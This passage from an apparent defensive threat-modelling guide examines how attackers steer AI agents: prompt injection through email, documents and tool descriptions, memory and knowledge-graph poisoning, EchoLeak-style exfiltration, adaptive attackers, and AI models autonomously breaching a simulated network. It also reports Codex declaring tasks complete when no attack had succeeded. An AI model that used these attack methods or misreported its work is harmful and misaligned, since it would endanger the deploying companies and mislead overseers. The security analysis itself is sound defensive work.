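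| Pipeline can change the backups | None | Deployments can't update the backups, and production remains exposed |

Removing any one of three edges in this graph cuts every path. The company should remove the service account's permission to start jobs, because doing so also protects the production systems and probably has no downside. Taking the service account away from the agent would not be enough, because the script would still hold it.

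The smallest cut is therefore only a first approximation to the best one. A team can instead weight each edge by how hard it is to remove and look for the cut with the lowest total weight. If every step has a single precondition, standard algorithms find that cut quickly even in a very large graph. If some steps need several preconditions to hold together, an exact answer is much harder to compute, but the defender also has more places to intervene.

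Once the diverted payment is a second goal, removing the permission to start jobs is no longer enough, because that fraud uses the vendor records and the payment token instead. Unless the agent stops reading supplier email altogether, the company needs at least two cuts. The company could remove the permission and require a call to the supplier before any change of bank details takes effect.

### ATAG's rules for language models

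MulVAL's built-in rules do not cover a language model that treats a document as an instruction. ATAG, which Gandhi and colleagues built at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev, adds such rules for applications made of several agents. The analyst describes which agents take outside input, which produce the final output, what tools they have, how they pass messages or share memory, and which of them interact with the internet. The analyst also records the model behind each agent, that model's known weaknesses and any missing safeguards.

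One group of rules models the spread of misinformation. An agent is open to prompt injection if it takes outside input, its model has a recorded weakness to malicious links, and no filter cleans its input. A second agent that receives messages from the first is open to excessive agency, meaning it can act beyond its intended role, if its own model has a suitable weakness and it uses the internet. A third agent can then pass false information to the user. Another six rules describe a data leak through email.

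The known weaknesses come from a database that Gandhi and colleagues compiled because no standard catalogue linked attacks to specific language model versions. The database has 44 records on 37 model versions, drawn from three papers and the team's own attacks. Each record lists the attack, the model version, the matching OWASP category and ATLAS technique, the tools and permissions involved, the kind of harm, and the success rate if the source reported one. In one record, an attack extracts data with a 64% success rate through a malicious file placed among the documents that a small Llama 3 model consults.

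#### Two test applications

The first test application plans trips. One agent extracts the destination and dates from a request, a second researches the city online and a third writes the itinerary. The attacker slips into the request an instruction to favour a particular website, whose pages contain hidden text. The research agent reads the hidden text, and the itinerary sends the traveller to a place the attacker chose.

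In the second application, an orchestrator passes work to agents that fetch, categorise, prioritise and reply to email. The attacker first sends an email that makes the categorising agent reveal its instructions in a reply. With that knowledge, the attacker writes a second email that makes the replying agent search the mailbox for confidential messages and send back what it finds. All agents in both applications run on GPT-4o mini.

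ATAG produced graphs that contained every attack step Gandhi and colleagues had demonstrated in two scenarios. The tests show that MulVAL's logic can express attacks on agents, but they don't show that ATAG would find an attack the team had not thought of, because the team had written the rules for those scenarios. Gandhi and colleagues leave larger applications to future work.

ATAG could also produce a falsely reassuring graph in two ways. Its rule for prompt injection requires a missing input filter, so the entry step disappears once the analyst records that a filter exists, even if the filter stops only half of all attacks. The rules also require a recorded weakness for the model in use. There are 44 records for 37 model versions, and most versions have only one, so an empty graph may mean only that nobody has recorded the relevant weakness. A company using a newer model would have to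 test it and add its own records.

### What path scores leave out

ATAG also ranks paths. It scores each step by multiplying the scores of the step's preconditions by a score for the rule itself. If a precondition is a weakness in a model, its score is the weakness's recorded success rate. If several steps lead to the same goal, the goal takes the highest of their scores. The final goal's score becomes the path's score, and the analyst reviews the paths from highest score to lowest.

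Taking the highest score is reasonable for choosing which path to examine first, but it is a poor estimate of the chance that an attacker succeeds. Suppose two paths lead to the backups, with probabilities of 0.12 and 0.10. The maximum is 0.12. If the two paths are independent, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − 0.12) × (1 − 0.10) = 0.208, or about 0.21.

Paths through the same agent are rarely independent. If both begin with the same manipulated email, and that first step has a probability of 0.3, the remaining steps have probabilities of 0.4 and one third. The chance that at least one path works is then

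0.3 × [1 − (1 − 0.4) × (1 − 1/3)] = 0.18.

The gap between 0.12 and 0.18 matters most when the team decides what to fix:

| Repair | Score by the maximum | Chance that at least one path works |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Remove the 0.10 path | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Halve the chance of the shared first step | 0.06 | 0.09 |

If the risk score is the probability of the most likely path, removing the second path leaves the score unchanged, even though it cuts the real risk by a third. The error grows with the number of paths. Ten paths of 0.10 each still score 0.10, but the chance that at least one works is about 0.65 if they are independent and just under 0.30 if they share the same first step. When the first step is shared, adding more paths can't raise the chance above 0.3, the probability of that step, which is a good reason to put effort into defending it.

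Multiplying the scores of preconditions causes the opposite error when one precondition appears more than once. In ATAG's rules for the email application, the final data leak depends on the first agent's injection both directly and through other preconditions. Applying the calculation literally includes the injection's score four times. A score of 0.5 would contribute 0.5⁴, or about 0.06, although the attacker has to succeed at that step only once. An analyst can avoid this by calculating the chance of each distinct event once and then working out which combinations of events reach the goal.

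ATAG calculates an individual agent's risk score by multiplying the success rate of attacks by an estimate of impact, which is the number of direct and indirect connections the agent has with other agents. The procurement agent works alone, so its estimated impact and risk score are both zero, even though it can reach the backups. A scheduling assistant that could do nothing worse than book the wrong room would score far higher if it exchanged messages with nine other agents.

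Gandhi and colleagues call the count a heuristic, and it may be a fair one for an application whose agents have similar powers. For a company whose agents hold very different credentials, a better measure is the worst harm an agent could do through any system it can reach. The manufacturer already has a ranking of these harms and can estimate the losses in money later.

### Candidate paths and confirmed paths

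The paths in these graphs are hypotheses, and software can generate them much faster than people can check them. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with three small tools that each run a command. One passes the agent's input to the command, another replaces the input with fixed text before the command runs, and the third checks the input against a list of permitted values. A scanner that only looks for dangerous operations would flag all three.

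Cui's tool, AgentSecGraph, starts from each such operation and works backwards through the code, looking for evidence that an agent's input could influence the operation and for anything that might guard it. The tool labels the resulting edges with terms such as "may depend on" and "may guard", because reading code can't establish that an attacker could use a connection or that a guard is sufficient.

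Cui ran it on 67 open-source agent projects with 37,542 source files. In 51 minutes on an ordinary laptop, it found 23,866 sensitive operations. It found evidence that an input influences 41% of them, and a possible guard for 13%. Cui then reproduced 22 behaviours in controlled conditions. One was a confirmed vulnerability, one awaited disclosure, and the other 20 had protections or limits on their use that kept them from counting as vulnerabilities. Those 22 were not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate how many of the operations are exploitable. But a security team that treated all 23,866 as findings would waste a lot of work.

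The run also found no explicit evidence of privileges. The code may show that an agent can send a request to an internal system, but the rights of the service account that signs the request are usually recorded elsewhere. For the manufacturer, AgentSecGraph might find the first half of the route, from email to tool call, but the company would need a permission graph like BloodHound's for the rest.

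#### Testing the path in the running agent

*AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that finds candidate attack paths and then tests them. The tool uses an agent's code and configuration to build a graph of its components, then marks possible weaknesses and existing safeguards on the graph. It searches for paths from inputs an attacker can influence to sensitive operations and discards duplicates. For each remaining path, a language model writes a test of up to five turns that fits the agent's normal work. The tool runs the test with the safeguards in place and checks whether a security violation occurred.

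AgentLens produced 70 paths and confirmed 44 vulnerabilities in five widely used coding agents, taking about 40 minutes per agent. Twelve of the vulnerabilities now have entries in the public register of software vulnerabilities. Lv and colleagues also tested AgentLens on 20 known vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, the open-source agent that MITRE investigated. It found 15 and reported no false positives. The underlying model, Claude Opus 4.6, found at most two on its own.

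The number of weaknesses was a poor guide to the number of paths. Of the five agents, Goose had 303 components that AgentLens marked as weak but only 12 paths, while Aider had 60 and 19 paths. One of Aider's confirmed vulnerabilities combined two small omissions. A file in a code project gave an internal network address as the location of some documentation. Aider asked the user to approve the download, which a reviewer could easily have taken for a safeguard, but neither the component that passed on the address nor the one that fetched from it checked where it led.

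Older tools struggled to test candidate paths. AgentFuzz, which looks for flaws that a single prompt can trigger, found 171 chains of calls in Aider and generated 30 test messages from the relevant ones, but none reached a sensitive operation. Agent Audit, which only reads code, mistook dummy keys in test files for real credentials. Lv and colleagues tested AgentLens mainly on coding agents and don't know how many vulnerabilities they missed in the five agents. Its formula for choosing which paths to test first favours severe weaknesses and short paths but ignores what lies at the end of each path. This didn't affect their results because they tested every path, but a company with a limited budget should start with the paths to its highest-ranked systems.

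#### Who decides that an attack worked

*AgentXploit* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) separates candidate paths from confirmed ones most strictly. One agent reads the source code and records each possible path, with its entry point, the sensitive operation, the relevant code and the preconditions. A second agent attacks an isolated copy of the system, using only the interface a real attacker would have. Only a separate program, which checks the state of the target, can confirm a path.

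The strictness is justified. When Liang and colleagues gave the same tasks to OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, it ended 92 of its 216 runs by declaring the work complete, although the verifier had found no successful attack. Most of those runs still had budget left.

They tested AgentXploit on 72 known vulnerabilities in 12 projects, averaging over three runs:

| Task | Success |
|---|---|
| Find the path from the code alone | 71.8% |
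| Carry out the attack after receiving a description of the vulnerability | 88.0% |
| Find the path and carry out the attack | 59.3% |
| The same full task with Codex | 38.4% |
| Codex with AgentXploit's token budget | 46.3% |

Discovery was the harder part. In the first run, 20 of the 29 failures happened because the first agent missed the path. One path it did find was in the agent AutoGPT, where a function accepted a web address from the language model, inserted the company's access key into it and contacted the address. Codex opened the right file but moved on to another. To see the danger, an agent had to connect both the attacker's ability to influence the address and the fact that the key would be sent with it.

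Reported candidates can also be wrong. In the one project where Liang and colleagues checked every candidate, two of the five matched the intended kind of vulnerability, one was a real problem of another kind, and two were false positives. Five candidates are too few to give a reliable rate, but these results show why the records need testing.

A failed test doesn't clear a path, however. For attacks that arrive through outside data, like a supplier's email, AgentXploit succeeded only 71.8% of the time even with a description of the vulnerability (the match with the discovery rate above is a coincidence). Suppose that 60% of candidates are real, the test confirms 71.8% of the real ones, and false ones always fail. After a failed test, the chance that the path is real is

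0.6 × 0.282 ÷ (0.6 × 0.282 + 0.4) ≈ 0.30.

The team should therefore require more proof for repairs that take more work or cause more disruption. Removing an unused permission takes so little work that the manufacturer can do it on the basis of the candidate path alone. If the repair would disrupt every deployment, it is worth testing the path first. The company could build a copy of the system with disposable backups, send the agent a harmless instruction by email, and check the pipeline's own log, rather than the agent's account, to see whether a job started.

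### Connections that nobody granted

An attack graph contains only the connections that someone recorded or that rules can derive from those records. If it shows no path to a critical system, that system is safe only to the extent that the list of connections is complete. This was always a weakness of the method, since human attackers also find unknown flaws, but it is more serious with AI agents because a capable agent may create a new connection itself. It could discover a flaw in an internal service, find a password in an old file or write a program that does what its own tools can't.

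In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, published a test in which AI models had to find and use an attack route through Zero Energy, the hardest of its simulated company networks, without human help. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network had been through threat modelling and a security design review, and its builders had not planted any route for an attacker.

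EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Progress had been quick. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network, Claude Mythos Preview, did so only in April.

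AISI estimated GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost at $168 a run. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). One $50,000 payment from the manufacturer could cover almost 300 runs at the median price. Attackers may now find it worthwhile to target companies that once seemed too small to justify days of an expert's time.

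The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards against misuse, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. A public version of the model might refuse the task, and a real company might notice the intrusion within five hours. Twelve successes on one network are also weak evidence about other networks. GPT-6 Astra still fails on many targets. It solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation that the security company Irregular carried out with OpenAI.

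These conditions limit what the test shows about the chance of a successful attack on a given company, but they are a much weaker reason to keep the assumption behind the graph. People had modelled the threats to this network and reviewed its design, and the AI models still found routes that nobody had created on purpose. The setup error also counts against the assumption, because real networks contain such errors too.

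OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as "Critical" if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. After preliminary tests of Astra, the company said it could not rule out that level. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the AISI results by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

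Unlike the models in the test, the procurement agent has not been told to attack the network, and it can act only through its tools. How much this protects the company depends on what those tools can do. If the agent could only read mail, edit vendor records and submit payments, it would have few ways to look for new routes. A tool that runs commands or sends requests to any internal system gives it many more, and the procurement agent has such a tool.

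A team can allow for unknown edges by counting how many would have to appear before a path opened. Suppose the manufacturer removes the recorded path by revoking the service account's permission to start jobs. The agent can still send requests to the pipeline, so a single flaw in the pipeline's login check would reopen the route, which is too small a margin for the highest-ranked systems. If a firewall also blocks the agent's server from contacting the pipeline, the attacker needs two new edges. If the manufacturer also keeps a copy of the backups that no pipeline credential can change, the attacker needs at least three to destroy every copy.

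Defenders can use the same models to look for edges they failed to record. In a two-week exercise, AISI had several frontier models search a staging version of its own research platform for configuration errors, and its staff found and fixed several real problems. Using a staging version is sensible because a model's mistakes there can't damage production. The manufacturer could do the same with a copy of its pipeline, as long as the copy's credentials don't work on the original.

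## How attackers steer an agent

The attack graph was based on the pessimistic assumption that anyone who can supply text to an agent can steer it. To decide which paths to work on first, the manufacturer needs to know what an attacker must control on each path, how long the attacker's influence lasts and how often an attempt succeeds.

Attackers can steer an agent by giving it false instructions or false facts. An insider may need neither, because the agent will carry out requests for actions that the insider has no permission to take directly. Prompt injection filters mainly detect instructions, so they offer little protection against false facts or ordinary requests.

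| Route | What the attacker must control | What the agent does | How long the influence lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email and retrieved documents | Text the agent will read | Follows an instruction in the text | One run, or every run that retrieves the text |
| Tool descriptions | The text that explains a tool to the model | Chooses the attacker's tool, or obeys its description | Until someone corrects the description |
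| Tool responses | The tool, or some of the data it returns | Takes the response as fact or instruction | Usually one run |
| Stored memory | One run in which the agent saves a note | Applies the note to later tasks | Until someone deletes the note |
| Shared knowledge bases | Write access to the records or to whatever feeds them | Reasons correctly from false records | Until someone corrects the records |
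| Third-party components | A supplier's software or its updates | Runs the component with the agent's access | Until someone replaces the component |
| Other agents | An agent whose messages this one trusts | Acts on the message | One task, unless the agent stores the result |
| Plain requests | Permission to ask | Uses its higher privileges for the requester | One request, repeatable while the permission lasts |

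The last column describes the influence on the agent, but the effects can last longer than that influence. In the bank-details fraud, the agent's run may end within a minute, but every later payment goes to the wrong account.

### Instructions in email, documents and tools

Email is the easiest route into the procurement agent because the attacker needs only its address. Attacking through documents that an agent retrieves by search takes a little more work, since the attacker has to place the text where the search will find it and word it to match a likely question.

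EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, combined the two. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their email, files and chats. Aim Labs, Aim Security's research group, disclosed the flaw in June 2025, after Microsoft had fixed it. An attacker sent an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot, worded as if for a human reader, which got it past Microsoft's injection filter. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email alongside confidential material. Following the instructions, Copilot put some of that material into the address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser sent the data out when it automatically fetched the image.

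The employee didn't have to click on anything or even open the email. Microsoft said that it knew of no affected customers. For threat modelling, the most useful detail is that the data left through the software that displayed Copilot's answer, so an inventory of Copilot's tools might have shown nothing that could send data to a stranger. The manufacturer should therefore include the screen where its staff read the procurement agent's summaries in its list of destinations.

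Tool descriptions are easy to overlook because employees rarely see them, but an instruction in one reaches the model in every round, even if the agent never uses that tool. A description can also do harm without an instruction. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, so an attacker who publishes a tool can get agents to use it by praising it in the description. More capable models may not reduce the risk from poisoned descriptions. *Oracle Poisoning* (Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study, MCPTox, in which such models were more susceptible to them.

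An attacker may not need to control a tool to plant text in its response. Suppose the procurement agent checks new suppliers in a commercial register. The register is legitimate, but each company writes its own business description, and a fraudulent supplier can put an instruction there. The agent then receives the instruction from a source that the manufacturer pays for and trusts.

An attacker who compromises a third-party component can do more than try to persuade the model. If an attacker took over the software that converts the manufacturer's PDF invoices into text, they could replace the account number before the model read the invoice, and the model would see nothing suspicious. They might also copy any credentials the software could reach, in which case removing the software would not end their access.

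### Memory and shared knowledge

An injection saved to an agent's memory can become a standing instruction. A supplier's email might get the procurement agent to save a note that this supplier's bank details need no further checks. The attacker can then wait for weeks, and an investigator who reads only the email that preceded the fraudulent payment will find nothing wrong with it. Of ten related attack types, Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues list only memory poisoning as documented by researchers in the wild, citing a Microsoft report about instructions planted in AI assistants' memories.

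An agent's memory can also carry false facts. For example, one code-scanning assistant stores notes on past findings. A false note that a certain security check produces false alarms could lead the assistant to dismiss real vulnerabilities. This risk was inferred from public documentation, without attacking the product.

The main study examined a production code knowledge graph shared by many agents. This database had roughly 42 million nodes recording a company's functions and packages and the links between them. Agents queried it before answering developers' questions, using the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data. The tools used a shared database login that could write as well as read, so any authenticated user could alter the records.

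In one of six scenarios, the team added entries for a chain of three functions: one received a user's request, one cleaned the input and one queried the database. The cleaning function did not exist anywhere in the company's code. Before the change, the agent answered that it could not confirm that input on that path was cleaned. After the change, it reasoned correctly from the false evidence and concluded that the risk of SQL injection, in which an attacker hides database commands in ordinary input, appeared to be under control. The team later deleted the false entries.

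The team compared nine models by giving each a tool that returned these false entries and asking it 30 times whether the risk was mitigated. The nine were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash. One run timed out, and in the other 269 the model accepted the false claim. Repeating the test with a live poisoned database gave consistent results.

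The 100% figure includes six answers in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the claim with caveats. A stricter count gives that model 80%. The question also invited a yes-or-no answer. When the team asked three models for an open-ended security analysis instead, acceptance fell to 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 7% for GPT-5-mini and 55% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An agent that pays invoices is closer to the yes-or-no case, since it has to decide whether an account number matches the record.

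The three models tested were more likely to accept better forgeries. They never accepted entries with suspicious names, accepted entries with plausible names but some contextual flaw in 15% to 32% of runs, and accepted competent forgeries every time. They also mostly rejected planted code examples that were plainly insecure. A false bank account number has no such visible flaw, because account numbers look much alike.

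The closest parallel to the vendor records is a scenario in which the team altered an existing entry instead of adding a new one. Three models accepted the change in 97% to 100% of runs, even when they could compare the entry before and after. Suppliers do change banks, just as developers fix code, so a history of changes won't show which change is false.

One defence, read-only access, stopped anyone from altering the graph through the agents' tools, but not through other routes such as the software that loads the data. Instructions to verify every tool response had no measurable effect. When asked whether an attacker could have planted one named entry, the model identified the forgery in at least 97% of runs, but when asked only to reconsider, it raised as many alarms about clean data as about poisoned data. Giving the agent a second source, the code itself, cut acceptance of the poisoned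 data from 100% to between 0% and 25%, in up to ten runs for each of three models. The manufacturer could similarly compare a supplier's new account with the signed contract, provided the agent cannot edit the contract.

The study had no human comparison. An accounts clerk using vendor records with a false account number would probably send the payment there too, so part of the weakness may be in the records rather than the models. That would be a reason for the manufacturer to spend money on protecting the records before replacing its model.

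### Other agents and ordinary requests

An attacker who controls one agent can use it to reach others that trust its messages, so the attacker needs to deceive only the most exposed agent. In the six agencies' procurement scenario, other agents relied on the procurement agent's output and trusted its actions implicitly. If the manufacturer adds a scheduling agent that accepts delivery dates from the procurement agent, a supplier's email can influence the factory's schedule even though the scheduling agent never reads email. The influence lasts for one task unless the scheduling agent stores what it receives.

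A filter that looks for injected text can't catch a plain request, such as the insider asking the agent to clean up the firewall logs, because it comes through the channel meant for requests.

Making agents better at resisting hidden instructions does not automatically protect them against this route. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that Claude Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation it cannot verify more readily than the earlier Claude Opus 5. An insider could falsely tell the agent that the treasurer has approved a payment. The company using the agent has to check such claims outside the conversation, for example by making the payment system look for the treasurer's approval in its own records.

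### Measured success rates

The best recent figures for prompt injection come from system cards, in which developers describe how they tested a new model. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1, covers several settings and gives rates both per attempt and per scenario. A scenario is a specific combination of task, environment and harmful goal.

One of its tests is a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan runs and built with AISI, AISI's American counterpart and several AI developers. It uses 1,804 attacks from public competitions in 37 scenarios where agents write code, call tools or operate a computer through its screen. The attacks are fixed, not adapted to the model under test. Against Fable 5.1, which had no filters specific to prompt injection, an attacker had a 0.1% chance of success after one attempt, 0.7% after ten and 1.0% after 15. For Opus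 5 the figures were 0.4%, 3.6% and 4.8%.

Among other developers' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest attack success rate, at 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic does not know whether those models had extra safeguards. It also left out models that competitors had recently attacked, because attacks tailored to a model make it look worse. A company that uses GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 should not use any of these numbers to estimate its own risk.

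How often attacks succeed depends as much on the setting as on the model. After 15 attempts, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 4.1% of the time when it operated a computer through its screen, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use. The tool-use figure is the closest match for the procurement agent, which reads mail and submits payments through tools, but it doesn't measure the risk from an attacker who adapts.

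For adaptive attacks, Anthropic uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan. In the coding tests, Gray Swan trained Shade on the same 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against the new models. A stronger version of Shade was trained for longer and on more varied attacks. In the computer-use test, Gray Swan optimised the attacker directly on the 14 test cases. The browser test used fixed attacks that had worked against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. All rows below are for models using extended thinking. Each cell gives the success rate per attempt, then the scenarios with at least one success.

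| Model and test | Attempts per scenario | Without injection filters | With injection filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, coding | 200 | 9.26%; 31 of 40 | 2.05%; 18 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1, coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87%; 38 of 40 | 12.80%; 36 of 40 |
| Opus 5, coding | 200 | 2.68%; 27 of 40 | 0.39%; 11 of 40 |
| Opus 5, coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 90.93%; 40 of 40 | 18.21%; 40 of 40 |
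| Fable 5.1, computer use | 200 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 |
| Fable 5.1, browser | 10 | 2.64%; 10 of 110 | 0%; 0 of 110 |

An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered most of the requests in Fable 5.1's coding tests, because a separate filter meant to stop people from misusing Fable 5.1 for hacking flagged them as suspicious and redirected them. Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests in the first test and about 64% in the second, and every successful attack was against it. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered in the second test.

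A success rate therefore applies to a whole configuration, including the filters and any fallback model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the two newest Claude models are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so they may well have different rates. The manufacturer should find out whether its provider ever substitutes another model, because an attacker could trigger a substitution by adding text that sets off the filter.

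### Repeated attempts

A rate per attempt is the wrong number to enter in a threat model, because the attacker chooses how often to try. Suppose each malicious email has a 0.5% chance of steering the procurement agent. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* emails works is

1 − (1 − 0.005)ⁿ

If each malicious email has an independent 0.5% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 200 succeeds is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. An analyst who used 0.5% as the chance of a breach would understate it by a factor of more than 120. At one email per working day, 200 attempts take about ten months and cost the attacker almost nothing. One success may be enough if the attacker's goal is to plant a false memory or a false bank account.

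However, real attempts aren't independent. If an attacker sends the same email repeatedly, whatever made the first attempt fail will usually make the next one fail too. Differences between targets have a similar effect. Suppose each attempt works 5% of the time against one company in ten and never works against the other nine. The average rate is still 0.5%, but 200 attempts on each company will breach nearly all of the vulnerable ones and none of the others. The chance of a breach at a company picked at random is therefore about 10%, not 63%.

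Published tests show this effect. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the success rates of attacks on an older Claude model after one, ten and 100 attempts, and Anthropic's coding tests allow the same comparison.

| Test | Rate per attempt | Attempts | Expected if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
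| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 5, coding, with filters | 0.39% | 200 | 54% | 28% |
| Sonnet 5, coding, no filters | 0.3% | 200 | 45% | 18% |

The formula's estimates are too high in every row. For a given average success rate, differences between scenarios can only lower the chance of at least one success. The observed figures are still far above the per-attempt rates, about 70 times as high for Opus 5.

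Adaptation has the opposite effect because it raises the success rate of each attempt. An attacker who sees which emails get a reply can improve the next one. If the chance of success rose steadily from 0.5% on the first attempt to 2.5% on the two-hundredth, the chance of at least one success would be about 95%. Better attacks between the two versions of Shade raised the success rate against an unfiltered Opus 5 from less than 3% to more than 90% on the same 40 scenarios.

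The defender can adapt too. If the manufacturer noticed the attack after 50 emails and blocked it, an attacker with a constant success rate of 0.5% per email would have had only a 22% chance of succeeding. Anthropic calls its adaptive tests deliberately permissive because defenders can respond in this way and because real attackers usually don't know the details of the target's system. But an attacker can buy access to the same public model, build a rough copy of a procurement agent and practise on it without the manufacturer seeing any of the attempts. The copy would have different instructions and tools, so some attacks that worked on it would fail against the real agent.

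The useful input is the probability that a given attacker succeeds at least once over a whole campaign against the company's own configuration. The earlier path calculation used a probability of 0.3 for the shared first step, which would be reasonable for a campaign but very high for one email. The number of campaigns expected in a year is a separate estimate.

### Whether newer models and filters settle the matter

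Attack success rates have fallen a long way. VentureBeat reported that, in a test published in February 2026, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded on 17.8% of single attempts and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Filters reduced the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in two of the 14 scenarios in its own computer-use test. Cheaper models are also improving, as Pogorelec (2026) reports of Claude Haiku 5.5 in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*.

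In the browser test, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 when Anthropic switched on both a filter that inspects incoming data and another that blocks dangerous actions. Most attackers probably just send a few standard malicious emails, which will now usually fail against a well-protected agent. A company still running an older or unfiltered model would gain a lot by upgrading or adding filters.

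The improvement is less impressive against attackers who put in more work. Filters cut the stronger attacker's success rate against Opus 5 from 91% to 18% of attempts, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in each of the 40 scenarios. New attacks can also erase part of an apparent gain. The Decoder reported a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts when Opus 5 came out. Anthropic's later card, which added 670 attacks and nine scenarios and changed some test conditions, reports 4.8% for the same model.

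A result of zero is also uncertain. If none of 2,826 attempts succeeded, the true success rate could still be about 0.1%, the upper 95% confidence limit. At that rate, an attacker making 200 independent attempts would have almost a one in five chance of succeeding at least once. The browser attacks, which were not adapted to the model, succeeded in none of 110 scenarios, but the model could still be vulnerable in nearly 3% of similar scenarios.

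New models do not always improve in every respect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model does about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test, but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* lists pasted text in user messages as one area where the model behaves differently from Opus 5. A harness that pastes a supplier's email into the user's message may therefore get different results from one that delivers it as a tool response. The delivery route also mattered for GPT-5.1 in the knowledge-graph study, where the model rejected the false entries every time they came in a message and accepted them every time they came from a tool.

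OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Even if it were, attackers could still steer an agent with false records and plain requests. The manufacturer should assume that someone will eventually steer the agent onto its most damaging paths, such as the one to the backups, and should rely on limits outside the agent to protect them. Measured attack success rates are more useful for choosing between models and for estimating how often smaller frauds will get through.

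The manufacturer would get better estimates by testing its own agent than by copying a figure from a system card. It could write 20 scenarios based on the agent's real tasks, such as a changed bank account or a request to start a deployment job, and run 200 varied attempts at each on an isolated copy of the agent with the usual filters on. The team should deliver the attack text by the same route as in production and count the scenarios in which the agent fails at least once.

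## Credentials that nobody monitors

If an attacker steers the procurement agent into changing a supplier's bank details, the vendor database records a permitted change by an authorised account, which looks like any of the agent's legitimate changes. The damage depends on how soon someone notices and how quickly the company can withdraw the credential.

### Why misuse looks like normal work

An attacker who uses a valid credential doesn't leave the trail of failed logins that guessing passwords would. When an email leads the agent to edit a record in the vendor database, the database never receives that email. The email and the model's response are in the harness's logs, if the harness keeps any, and a different team may manage those logs.

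The evidence is even more scattered when several agents share a task. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a payment that goes wrong after separate agents plan it, look up information and carry it out. Each agent keeps only part of the record, so investigators struggle to find the cause. Keeping more logs only partly helps, because agents' logs are long and repetitive and some tools act outside what the company monitors.

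Shared accounts hide which program acted. The agent and the reporting script both use the old service account, so when one of them starts a deployment job, the pipeline's log names the account but not the program. Giving the agent its own account would distinguish it from the script, but eight employees and a timer can start the agent, so the log also has to show who or what began the task.

Many detection products learn how each employee normally behaves and raise an alert when someone logs in at 3 a.m. or downloads far more files than usual. An agent may do both every night. If the security team raises the alert thresholds to allow for this, a thief with the agent's credential can do the same without triggering an alert. The agencies warn that such software may not detect an impostor using a trusted agent's identity until a confirmed anomaly appears.

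Agents are easier to monitor than people in one respect, though. The procurement agent always runs on the same server with the same software, so the company can treat any use of its payment token from another address as suspicious. That rule would be unworkable for most employees; a salesperson, for example, may log in from an airport.

### Manipulated agents and stolen credentials

An attacker can manipulate an agent into misusing its own credential, or copy the credential and use it without the agent. The company has to know which has happened because the remedies differ. Revoking a stolen credential shuts out the thief, but if the problem is a false note in the agent's memory, the agent will misuse the replacement too. If the credential was stolen, the thief can still use it after the company stops the agent.

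| Log | Manipulated agent | Stolen credential |
|---|---|---|
| Target system | A permitted call from the agent's usual server | A permitted call, often from an unfamiliar address or program |
| Harness | A matching tool call and the text that came before it | No matching tool call |
| Agent's server | The agent running as usual | Nothing relevant, unless the thief is working from that server |

OpenAI divides the evidence in a similar way. Access gateway logs show which action the agent attempted and under what authority, server logs show the state of the machine, and harness logs help explain the action's purpose.

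The most useful check is to compare the target system's log with the harness's. Suppose the vendor database records 310 changes by the agent in a month and the harness records 298 requests for changes. The other 12 could have come from a thief or another program using the same credential, or the harness may have failed to log them. The comparison is much easier if the harness attaches a task number to every request and the database stores it.

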